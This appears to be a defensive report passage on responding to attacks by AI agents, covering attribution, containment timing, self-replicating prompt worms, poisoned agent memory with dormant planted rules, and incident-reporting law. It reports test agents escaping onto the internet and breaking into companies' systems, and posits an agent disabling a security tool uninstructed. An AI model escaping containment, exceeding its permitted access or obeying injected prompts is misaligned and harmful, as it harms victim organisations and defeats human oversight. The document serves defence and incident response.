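Many security specialists would have a victim stop the attack first and identify its source later. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues for established practice because the defences are the same whether the operator is a human or a model. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for Sophos, likewise describes the OpenAI incident as more about containment than about the attacker.

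The cases support starting the immediate response before the attacker is identified. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials before it knew who the intruder was. PyPI removed Claude's package without knowing its source. If either had waited to find out who was responsible, more systems would have been exposed.

The opposing view is that too much else depends on knowing who was responsible. Anthropic's victims could hardly have asked for help or compensation before Anthropic told them they had been attacked. U.S. Senate (2026) correspondence with Meta called for disclosure obligations, which work only if the developer knows that its agent was responsible. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro argues that an agent's autonomy doesn't free the organisation that deployed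 it from responsibility.

Even when the organisation behind an attack is known, its legal liability may be unclear. Schneier asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how its case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out. One difference is that Robert Morris released the worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That weakens the case for a criminal charge, but leaves open whether OpenAI was careless.

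Deterrence requires the most certainty about who was responsible, because governments can't sensibly punish a model or an internet address. Schneier also suggested that the same attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. A government that named a sponsor after two days, based on the model or tool used, could start a dispute over a failed experiment.

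Separating the five questions narrows the disagreement. A team needs to know quickly which software acted and which accounts it used, because it can't remove an attack it hasn't traced. The police can identify the attacker and any sponsor later. At Brackwater, the team needs to find the false account number in the assistant's memory as well as recover the $40,000.

The search for the machine behind the attack shouldn't wait, though, because finding it can protect other victims. Hugging Face had expelled OpenAI's agents by 16 July, but on 19 July agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the tests only after its own investigation had started, and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July. A victim that finds another company's server name or credentials in an attack should therefore call that company immediately, because it may be the source or another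 victim.

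## Can containment be fast enough, and who should trigger it?

A team can stop a spreading attack without knowing who is behind it, but it has to act faster than the attack spreads. The time it has depends on the reproduction number, *R*, a term from epidemiology. Here it means the average number of other systems that one compromised system compromises before somebody contains it.

Suppose a compromised agent contacts *c* other agents an hour, takes over each with probability *p*, and stays active for *D* hours. Then:

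*R* = *c* × *p* × *D*

If *R* is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

With six contacts an hour and a one-in-five chance of success (*c* = 6, *p* = 0.2), a compromised agent compromises an average of 1.2 others an hour, or one every 50 minutes. To keep *R* below 1, the team has to contain compromised agents in under 50 minutes on average. It should aim for much less, because an outbreak that dies out slowly can still do a lot of harm. When *R* is below 1, one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, including the first.

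| Average time to containment | *R* | Average total of compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 25 minutes | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40 minutes | 0.8 | 5 |
| 49 minutes | 0.98 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 1.2 | Can keep growing until few targets are left |

A few missed agents can greatly increase the average containment time. If a team contains nine agents out of ten within 10 minutes but takes 10 hours to find the tenth, the average is 69 minutes and *R* is about 1.4. The laboratory network worm started its second wave from a single copy that the researchers had missed.

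The team can also reduce *c*. Zha and Wang found that their worm's speed depended mainly on how often the agents woke to check their task files. If agents send one round of messages each time they wake, lengthening the interval from 30 minutes to two hours cuts their contacts to a quarter and extends the limit from 50 minutes to 200. A company could do this as soon as it suspected a worm, without switching anything off.

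The formula describes only the early part of an outbreak, when nearly every agent contacted is still uninfected. It also doesn't cover attacks that reach many victims from one source. A poisoned add-on could compromise 500 agents on the same morning even if none of them passed it on, and an attacker using ARTEX uses their own server to pick targets. In those cases, fast containment limits the damage to each victim but doesn't stop the attacker from reaching the next one.

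### Two services that infect each other

When services differ, a single average across them can hide the problem. This table uses invented numbers to show how many new cases one compromised agent in each service causes before someone contains it.

| Source of infection | New cases in service A | New cases in service B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in service A | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| One agent in service B | 1.2 | 0.3 |

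An outbreak confined to either service would die out, because each compromised agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent in the same service. Spread between the two services keeps it going. If 100 agents in service A are compromised, they cause 40 new cases in A and 150 in B, for a total of 190. The next rounds have about 301, 530 and 877 cases. Growth is uneven at first but settles at a factor of 1.69 per round, which is the reproduction number for the pair and the largest eigenvalue of the table.

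Suppose the team responsible for service A halves its response time. Each agent in A then causes half as many new cases, but *R* for the pair falls only to 1.20, so the outbreak still grows. If both teams halve their response times, *R* falls to 0.85. Even then, one case leads to six or seven compromised agents on average.

Cutting the connection between the services can work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar invented example and gives a test for two services that can't sustain an outbreak alone. The test compares two products. The first is the two crossing numbers multiplied together, here 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The second comes from subtracting each service's own number from 1 and multiplying the results, here 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The outbreak can sustain itself only if the first product is larger.

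Cutting A-to-B spread from 1.5 to below 0.35 would therefore be enough, even if neither team responded faster. Blocking it completely would lower *R* to 0.4. At Brackwater, someone could stop the mail assistant from reading the chatbot's tickets while customer service staff kept reading them.

### How fast attackers move

The FBI launched a 90-day campaign called Countershift on 30 November 2026 (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). Its first guide, *Countershift 01*, cites four durations to show how little time defenders have. One comes from a November FBI warning about ARTEX, and the other three come from security firms. The guide's 29-minute average matches CrowdStrike (2026), and its 72-minute figure matches Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents.

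| Time | What it measures | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | From first targeting an organisation to privileged access, in some intrusions | FBI, November 2026 |
| 29 minutes | Average time for criminals to move beyond the first system they reached | CrowdStrike, intrusions in 2025 |
| 72 minutes | Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions | Palo Alto Networks, intrusions in 2025 |
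| 15 minutes | From the announcement of a flaw to the first scans for it | FBI, citing the firm behind the 72-minute figure; no year given |

Two of these are fast cases, and a team shouldn't plan as if every intrusion were this fast. Three quarters of the intrusions behind the 72-minute figure took longer. The trend is still worrying because the same measure was 285 minutes a year earlier, according to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*. CrowdStrike's fastest case took 27 seconds, which is too short for anyone to approve containment.

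These times measure how fast attackers move, while *D* measures how fast defenders respond, but the first gives a rough limit for the second. An intruder who moves to a new system every 29 minutes compromises about two an hour, so the team would have to contain each system in under 29 minutes to keep *R* below 1. This estimate is crude because the 29-minute average covers only the first move and comes mostly from ordinary intrusions. Nobody knows how quickly a self-replicating prompt would spread through commercial assistants.

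#### Where the defender's time goes

A defender needs time to notice the attack, decide what to do, and do it. Suppose Brackwater takes 20 minutes to notice a compromised agent, 45 to find someone with the authority to stop it, and 5 to stop it. With a total of 70 minutes and the same six contacts an hour, *R* is 1.4. If the on-call responder already has permission to stop the agent, the decision might take 5 minutes, which would reduce the total to 30 minutes and *R* to 0.6.

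But advance permission can't make up for slow detection. If Brackwater needed an hour to notice the agent, *R* would be at least 1.2 even with an instant response. Palo Alto Networks often found afterwards that the evidence had been in the logs, but during the attack the victims had to piece it together from several disconnected sources. This supports monitoring the AI layer, at least for attacks that leave their clearest traces there.

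### Deciding before the warning arrives

Like CISA, the FBI wants organisations to settle approvals in advance. An organisation writes down which protections act automatically, what the on-call responder may do alone, and which decisions stay with the service owner, who has authority over the service. It also names a deputy for each decision in case the usual person can't be reached.

A company should first check what its existing protections do, since some that it relies on may only send an alert. It should also ask its suppliers what they block on their own, what they only report, and what they will never do without approval.

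Brackwater might divide the decisions like this:

| Who acts | What they may do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Software, automatically | Hold a suspicious email before any assistant reads it; stop one employee's assistant from sending for an hour | The sending limit lapses after an hour; a responder releases or keeps the email |
| On-call responder, alone | Revoke a coding agent's keys; end an employee's sessions; stop chatbot tickets from reaching the mail assistant | The responder restores access after a check |
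| Service owner or deputy | Switch off the mail assistant for everyone; take the chatbot offline | The owner restarts the service once it is clean |

The FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible automatic actions. Each should have a review time, and the organisation should decide which can lapse and which stay in place until someone confirms the danger has passed. The owner of a service writes down in advance what would justify taking the whole service offline, such as confirmed attacker control, data theft in progress or a risk to safety. Some industrial systems are safer in a restricted mode than fully stopped, and this might apply to machinery in Brackwater's factory.

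An organisation can test this within a week. The FBI suggests choosing one service, one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and two protections. Staff trigger a protection and check that it worked and notified the right person. That person then undoes it, and staff repeat the everyday task. In a separate exercise, the usual approver can't be reached and the deputy has to decide.

The guide's focus on one service and one owner is sensible for a first test, but a company with several AI services needs to go further. Brackwater's four services have four owners. If customer service gave the on-call responder full authority and the software department didn't, the result could resemble the invented example in which only one team responded faster. The owners should at least agree on who may cut each connection between their services, which is easier to ask of them than letting someone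 else shut their service down.

### Containing a compromised agent

1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled runs. Pausing it is usually better than killing it, because a paused agent keeps its current text for investigators and can resume if the alarm was false. In an abstract for a 2026 NIST workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warns that responders may have to choose between killing an agent in the middle of its work and isolating a database on which other systems depend. A coding agent stopped halfway through an update could leave an invoice paid but not marked as paid, so someone has to note what it was doing.
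2. Revoke its tokens and end its open sessions. The FBI warns that blocking new sign-ins may leave an existing session running, and that service accounts and API tokens need the same treatment as employees' accounts. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity played a significant part in nearly 90% of its investigations. The team should store the replacement keys where the compromised agent can't read them.
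3. Cut off the tools that would let the attack continue through other agents. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in another workshop abstract that containment has to follow what an agent is authorised to do rather than where it sits on the network. A mail assistant can reach every mailbox it has permission to use, whichever network segment it is in. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and making shared storage read-only.
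4. Quarantine the messages and memory entries that carry the attack, so that no agent can read them but investigators still can. This includes the memory of agents that refused to do anything harmful, since they can still be carriers.
5. Preserve the evidence. The team saves sign-in and administrative records before the system overwrites them, and copies the prompts, memory, rules files, tool settings and model version. The FBI recommends keeping authentication and administrative logs for at least 90 days.

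The first four steps come before most of the evidence work because the agent can keep infecting others until they are complete. However, the team should first copy any evidence those steps would destroy, such as the text a running agent is working on, if it can do so in a minute or two.

The order also depends on where the agent runs. In an ARTEX attack, it runs on the attacker's machine, so the victim has no agent to stop and should begin by revoking tokens and ending sessions. Brackwater can switch off access for supplier A's mail assistant but can't pause the program and copy its working text, so it should have supplier A's emergency contact ready.

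Lambros adds that investigations of AI agents fail if the organisation hasn't recorded, before the incident, what it would need to reproduce the agent's behaviour. An agent can respond differently to the same email on different days, so a copy of the email alone may prove very little.

### Removing what could start it again

The attack may still be stored where an ordinary clean-up wouldn't reach. Replacing the model usually doesn't help, because injected text leaves the model unchanged and a replacement would read the same memory.

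Searching the memory for the attacker's wording isn't enough either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how an attacker can plant a rule with one message and activate it weeks later with another. The team may find the second message but miss the rule, which could look like an ordinary note. The paper therefore recommends rebuilding memory from records with a known source, instead of restoring the whole database and hoping it is clean.

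The memory entries in Brackwater's mail assistant don't show which email they came from, so the safe choice is to delete everything it saved since the first malicious message arrived. If nobody knows when that was, its entire memory has to be deleted. Employees would lose genuine preferences, but they can enter those again.

Deleting a malicious email from a mailbox may leave a copy, and any summaries of it, in the retrieval database that the assistant searches. After removing the malicious emails, including copies in sent mail, the team should have the database rebuilt from what remains.

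Start-up settings include rules files, task files, add-ons and hooks. Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that *Compositional Threat Analysis* counts in about 323 packages in May 2026, put one command in the coding agent's settings and another in the code editor's. The editor command ran whenever someone opened the project folder. The malware then copied the commands into other projects it found on the computer. A developer who cleaned only the project where the problem appeared would have left the others infected. It is safer to reinstall add-ons from known versions and restore rules files from a copy that no agent can edit.

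The agents also shouldn't have access to the accounts that control backups. Otherwise, an attack could delete or contaminate the copies the team needs for recovery. The paper recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

#### Checking for reinfection before restart

Restarting too early can undo this work. In the invented two-service example, one compromised agent left in service B would cause 1.2 new cases in service A. If the team cleaned A and reconnected it while B was still infected, A would probably be infected again.

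A careful restart might go like this:

1. Start the agent with new credentials and no permission to send messages, run commands or write to shared files.
2. Give it ordinary tasks and a few harmless test messages, then restart it at least once, because some attacks run only at start-up.
3. Compare its memory, rules and settings with the clean copies, and look for changes that nobody requested.
4. Allow it to send messages within a small group of employees.
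5. Restore the connections between services last, after every service has passed the same checks.

The agent may still hold a dormant rule after a clean test result, since the testers don't know what would activate it. The team should keep more detailed logs for several weeks and be ready to repeat the containment steps. For the same reason, it makes sense to delete doubtful memory entries even if the agent seems to behave normally.

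### The cost of stopping the wrong service

Automatic containment will sometimes stop legitimate work. It is still worthwhile when *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *q* is the share of alarms that are real, *C* is the harm done by a wrongful shutdown, and *L* is the net harm prevented by a correct one.

The following costs for Brackwater are invented. They assume that each hour without the mail assistant costs $5 per employee and that checking an alarm costs $15.

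| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false | Net saving if it is real | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one employee's assistant for an hour | $20 | $100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Switch off the mail assistant for all 900 employees for four hours | $18,000 | $200,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Stop all four AI services and order processing for a day | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2 in 3 |

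With 10 worms in a million messages, about one in 1,500 alarms from the Virtual Donkey guardrail would be real at its better error rate, and about one in 13,000 at its rate for the Clinton emails. Stopping one assistant after an alarm would be worthwhile only at the better rate. A single alarm would not justify switching off the whole service at either rate. Switching it off would require much better evidence, such as the same outside text appearing in several services.

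The result depends heavily on the $100,000 saving, which is a guess. If a typical worm cost Brackwater only $10,000, 1 alarm in 500 would have to be real, and even the narrow action wouldn't be worthwhile. Employees' patience matters too. If every false alarm left someone without the assistant for an hour, managers would probably have the feature turned off within a month.

The time of day can change whether automatic shutdown is justified. If only ten people use the mail assistant at three in the morning, switching it off for four hours costs about $200, which is worthwhile even if only 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. Human decisions also take longest at that hour. Brackwater could sensibly allow broader automatic action at night than during the day, though not for the chatbot if customers abroad rely on it then.

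#### An attacker who wants the shutdown

The calculation assumes that false alarms are accidental, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. If one worm-like email made Brackwater switch off its mail assistant for everyone, anybody could cost the company $18,000 by sending one, and could repeat it the next day. If the email stopped only the recipient's assistant, the attacker would have to reach all 900 employees to stop every assistant. That would cost Brackwater about $4,500, assuming one check covered all the copies. If the software held only the email itself, the attacker would gain almost nothing.

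Automatic action should therefore start with the suspicious item and extend to the service only when there is evidence that an agent has acted on that item. Even then, an attacker could copy a paragraph from Brackwater's standard quotation into a malicious email, and a badly designed rule would hold every genuine quotation too.

Blocking internet addresses carries a similar risk. Cloud providers reassign addresses and attackers fake program labels, so software that immediately blocked everything listed in the FBI's December notice could cut off a supplier or the company's own security scanner.

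Brackwater could limit the number of automatic shutdowns per day, but an attacker might use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real attack. Once the limit is reached, the software should wake someone up and keep holding suspicious emails in the meantime.

The FBI acknowledges a risk on both sides, since a responder who shuts off the wrong account may interrupt essential work, while one who holds off until the misuse is certain lets the attacker carry on. It suggests agreeing in advance on signs that justify immediate action, such as an employee reporting a sign-in request they didn't make. An attacker can trigger that response too, but only for one account at a time, and the employee can soon get back in.

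### What trials have measured

Several experiments, including Zha and Wang's test of their own defence, have tested automatic blocking, which is related to automatic response but easier. In the AgentWorm study, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the attack never completed its infection chain when agents ran in a sandbox. The most effective warning in the agents' prompts reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

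The sandbox is off by default, though, and few people seem to turn it on, which limits how much it can help. AgentWorm reports that none of the 82 readable public configurations had it switched on, although those configurations may not be typical.

Strict controls can also prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from deciding what an agent does, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests while maintaining its security guarantee. Some of the other tasks might have failed even without CaMeL, so it prevented at most a third of the tasks from being completed.

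In one real case, PyPI's automatic checks took about an hour to remove Claude's malicious package. During that hour, another system ran the package about every four minutes, so even removal within ten minutes would have left two or three victims. This single case gives only a rough idea of how fast automatic response can be, and it can't show how often such checks remove harmless packages.

Attackers will also adapt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past most of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection more than 90% of the time, although many of those defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. A control that works against a fixed set of test messages might do much worse against an attacker who has studied it.

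These results leave open whether software should trigger containment or whether a person with advance permission is fast enough. A trial could compare three groups of security teams on copies of the same network of commercial AI services. The first group would use its normal approval process, the second would have an on-call responder with advance permission to act, and the third would have such a responder plus software that could take a narrow set of actions automatically. The organisers would release harmless self-replicating instructions at random times, including nights and weekends.

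They would time detection, decision and action separately, and record how many agents each instruction reached and how many hours of work were lost to wrongful shutdowns. Some testers would try only to provoke shutdowns. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also proposes measuring contacts, successful delivery, persistence and removal time for each pair of service types. These measurements would replace the invented numbers in the two-service table.

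If agents in one group infected 1.2 others on average and those in another infected 0.6, the trial would need about 40 independent releases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the number of new infections varies as it would for independent random events. If a few releases caused most of the spread, the trial would need more releases.

If the responders with standing authority kept *R* well below 1 at all hours, Brackwater could leave most decisions to them and avoid many wrongful shutdowns. If they managed it only during the day, automatic action at night would be justified. If all three groups failed because they took more than an hour to notice the instructions, Brackwater should spend its money on detection first.

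## Who must be told, and does the warning reach other victims?

If Brackwater finds a self-replicating prompt in its mail assistant, supplier A's other customers could search for the same prompt before it harms them. CISA's Chris Butera said in November that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). This works only if Brackwater reports the prompt, somebody passes the report on to the other customers, and those customers keep the records they need to search.

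The reproduction number *R*, the average number of other companies each infected company would infect without a warning, gives a rough idea of how many recipients have to act. If *R* is 1.5 and a warning protects a share *w* of all potential victims, each infected company infects an average of 1.5 × (1 − *w*) others, which is below 1 once *w* is more than a third. In general, *w* has to exceed 1 − 1/*R*. If 80% of companies receive the warning, half of those have the right logs, and half of those act in time, the warning protects only 20% and the outbreak can continue.

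### What to send when there is no file hash

A company that receives a file hash can load it into a scanner and have an answer within the hour. Injected text has no equivalent, so the warning has to describe the attack well enough for someone else to recognise a different version of it. For the false account number that cost Brackwater $40,000, a useful warning might look like this:

| Part of the warning | What Brackwater could report | Where another company would look |
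|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | A request for a quote, with hidden text that gives a new bank account for a known supplier | Incoming mail and the assistant's retrieval database |
| Fixed details | The account number and the sender's address | Mailboxes and payment records |
| Affected integrations | Supplier A's mail assistant with memory switched on, and a coding agent that receives its summaries | The inventory of AI agents |
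| Abused permissions | The assistant could save memories after reading outside mail; the coding agent could edit payment details | Permission settings |
| Order of actions | Outside email, memory write, seven quiet weeks, a summary with an added account number, a changed payment | Memory and tool call logs |

The fixed details, such as the attacker's bank account, are the quickest to search for, but the attacker can open another account. The order of actions is harder to change because the attack depends on it. Assistants often save a memory after reading an email, so a company that searched only for that step would find thousands of harmless examples. Searching the affected services for the whole sequence would work better.

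The warning should also explain what to do, which here means phoning suppliers to confirm any account number that changed after 2 March and checking the assistant's memory before paying another invoice.

Some of this information may be missing. James Perry of CrowdStrike, in an abstract published by NIST (2026), describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Microsoft warns that investigators may narrow down the cause of an AI incident without tracing it to a single defect. Brackwater should therefore send the account number and the name of the affected service immediately, label any guesses, and send the rest later.

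A warning could spread the attack if Brackwater pasted the injected text into an email, because the recipients' assistants would read it too. The email should only describe the text, with the exact wording in an encrypted attachment that assistants can't open.

CISA's new reporting form already keeps malicious files apart from the report. An organisation first submits the report, then uses its incident number to send the file through a separate form (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information.

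The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that CISA can recognise one campaign in reports from several victims. This should work well for ARTEX attacks but may work less well for injected text, because MITRE lists prompt injection in ATLAS, a separate catalogue for attacks on AI. Victims also report on the form whether an incident involved malware, tricking people, hacking techniques or an insider, and two victims of the same prompt could easily choose different answers.

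### The ten practices for AI developers

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the most detailed US guidance on reporting AI agent incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It appeared in October, after several developers' test agents had entered real companies' systems that summer. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance focuses particularly on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents, which could include Brackwater.

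All ten are voluntary, and the agencies divide them into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume |
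| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

The agencies want developers to apply least privilege, run agents on single-use machines, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and find the places where an agent could save instructions or copy its model. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should also have a quick way to stop an agent and a policy that software can enforce automatically in predefined situations.

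To prepare their staff, developers should agree on how to score an incident's severity, run drills, and work with independent auditors. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also caution developers against relying only on other AI systems to supervise the agents. METR's president had told Congress that month that such reliance was close to standard practice, because there is too much data for people to read.

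#### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of the agent or the operator's limits on its task. The harm doesn't have to involve computers, so an agent that moved machinery or made a payment without authority could also cause one.

A near-miss is an event that creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but doesn't become one. The network scan that OpenAI's staff traced to test agents on 27 June would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. It came about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so treating it as a warning could have been very valuable. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, most of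 the affected organisations have probably never heard about it.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys injected text, the agencies count its actions as instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A worm made of prompts is therefore a cybersecurity incident, like any other attack on a company's systems. Raunak and Cihon classify prompt injection the same way, under "AI under attack".

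This distinction is sensible for researchers, because an agent that obeys an attacker and one that ignores its operator need different fixes, but it is less helpful for warnings. If a worm spread through supplier A's assistants at 40 companies, supplier A could correctly decide that it wasn't primarily a control incident and that the three reporting practices didn't apply, even though the 40 companies would need the same warning either way.

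A company should send the warning before it classifies the incident, because the cause may still be unknown when the warning is most useful. Brackwater's team couldn't tell at first whether its assistant had invented the account number or taken it from an attacker. An incident can also have both causes. An agent might follow an injected order to copy some files, then disable a security tool that nobody had told it to touch.

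#### What the practices offer victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December opinion piece for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) criticised NIST's guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

A developer that followed the guidance would have a channel for victims' reports and would coordinate with victims after an incident. But the guidance is written for developers. A victim that didn't know whose agent had attacked it wouldn't know which developer's channel to use, and it would still have to decide for itself what evidence to save and what to ask for.

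NIST's SP 800-61r3 already covers much of what victims need to do, since much of the response is the same whoever the attacker is, but it has nothing specific about incidents caused by another company's agent. NIST could fill most of this gap with a one-page addition advising victims to ask the developer for the agent's logs, a list of the credentials it obtained, and confirmation that every copy has stopped.

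### Legal duties in December 2026

A company may have to report the same attack several times. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. State data breach laws and foreign rules add further requirements.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

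The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses like recruitment. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that other uses follow in 2028. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, so this postponement doesn't cover it, but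 it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the duty before the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have between 2 and 15 days to report, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If supplier A's assistant runs on supplier A's own model, a single regulator would supervise both.

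#### NIS2

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, works through national laws and covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including machinery manufacturing. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning covers whether the cause might be malicious and whether other countries might be affected. The 72-hour notification includes indicators of compromise if there are any.

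The most useful part of NIS2 for other victims may be a separate duty to customers. An organisation that faces a significant cyber threat must tell customers who might be affected how to protect themselves. If supplier A discovered a worm in its assistants, Brackwater could then get a warning without waiting for a regulator to pass it on.

#### The United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its main duties depend on a final rule that CISA hasn't issued yet. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*. The rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although defence contractors and some other companies must report to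 other parts of government.

The rule would require covered organisations to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. As proposed in 2024, it would apply to about 316,000 organisations, including any in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as a small business. They would also have to keep logs and other records of a reported incident for two years. This would help with attacks that use an agent's memory, but only if the prompt logs still existed when the incident was discovered.

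The final rule may differ, since many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

#### What Brackwater and its suppliers would have to report

Suppose Brackwater makes pumps in both the United States and the EU.

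| Duty | Brackwater | Its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because none of its four services is high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, most capable models | No | Only a model's developer, and only after serious harm |
| NIS2 | Probably for a mail worm that leaked many customers' details; probably not for the $40,000 payment | Probably, if they sell cloud services in the EU and the incident is significant |
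| CIRCIA | Not yet; later, this may depend on its exact industry, because the size limits differ | Not yet; later, if the final rule covers them |

The $40,000 payment would probably trigger none of these duties. For cloud providers, EU rules treat a direct financial loss as significant if it exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The rules set no fixed threshold for manufacturers, but $40,000 is unlikely to count as a severe loss for a company with 900 employees.

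Yet the same hidden text might be in the memory of assistants at a hundred other companies. A warning is more valuable when more companies could be hit next, but the legal thresholds mostly depend on the harm an incident does. Brackwater should therefore be ready to report voluntarily, and its contract with supplier A should set a deadline for warnings that doesn't depend on how much money anyone has lost.

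### Playbooks and exercises

CISA's January 2025 AI playbook comes closer than the other available guides to a plan for warning others. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes companies regularly sharing what they know about malicious activity and trends, and sharing more specific information when they have an incident or find a vulnerability. The playbook has a checklist that runs from initial detection to technical analysis, which a CyberScoop contributor considered one of its most notable features.

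CISA used two exercises to develop the playbook. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the first, in 2024, brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office for four hours to work through a simulated attack on an AI system. The agency planned the second to test the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* confirms that both took place, but includes no measurements. Because the exercises were discussions, they can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not how long a warning takes to reach 500 companies or how many of those could use it.

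The other guides deal mostly with what happens inside one organisation. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 2024 guide from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses the system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The guide lists nine topics for a company's policy, including who makes decisions and what to communicate during and after an incident.

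In-Q-Tel also runs 60-minute role-playing exercises, including one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector. This scenario reflects In-Q-Tel's earlier analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The containment plan would still be useful against a worm, but the scenario gives staff no practice with an attack that spreads to other companies.

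OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, released an incident response guide for generative AI in July 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, followed with a framework in November. State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook* adapts both into a 72-hour plan for companies with 200 to 500 employees and no dedicated response team. In the plan, whoever discovers the problem saves the AI's exact output and tells the person in charge, who then classifies the incident.

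NIST's two workstreams, one on attacks on AI and one on misuse and malfunction, are at an earlier stage. The workstream on attacks is more relevant to prompt-borne worms and will update existing incident response practices.

| Guide | Main use | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Sharing information between companies and government | Two discussion exercises |
| In-Q-Tel's guidebook | Planning and decisions inside one organisation | Role-playing exercises, with no published results on spreading attacks |
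| OWASP and CoSAI guides | Handling an AI incident inside one organisation | No published trial of warnings between companies |
| The agencies' ten practices | Incidents during AI training and testing | Too new for published results |
| NIST's two workstreams | Future guidance on attacks, misuse and malfunction | Nothing to test yet |

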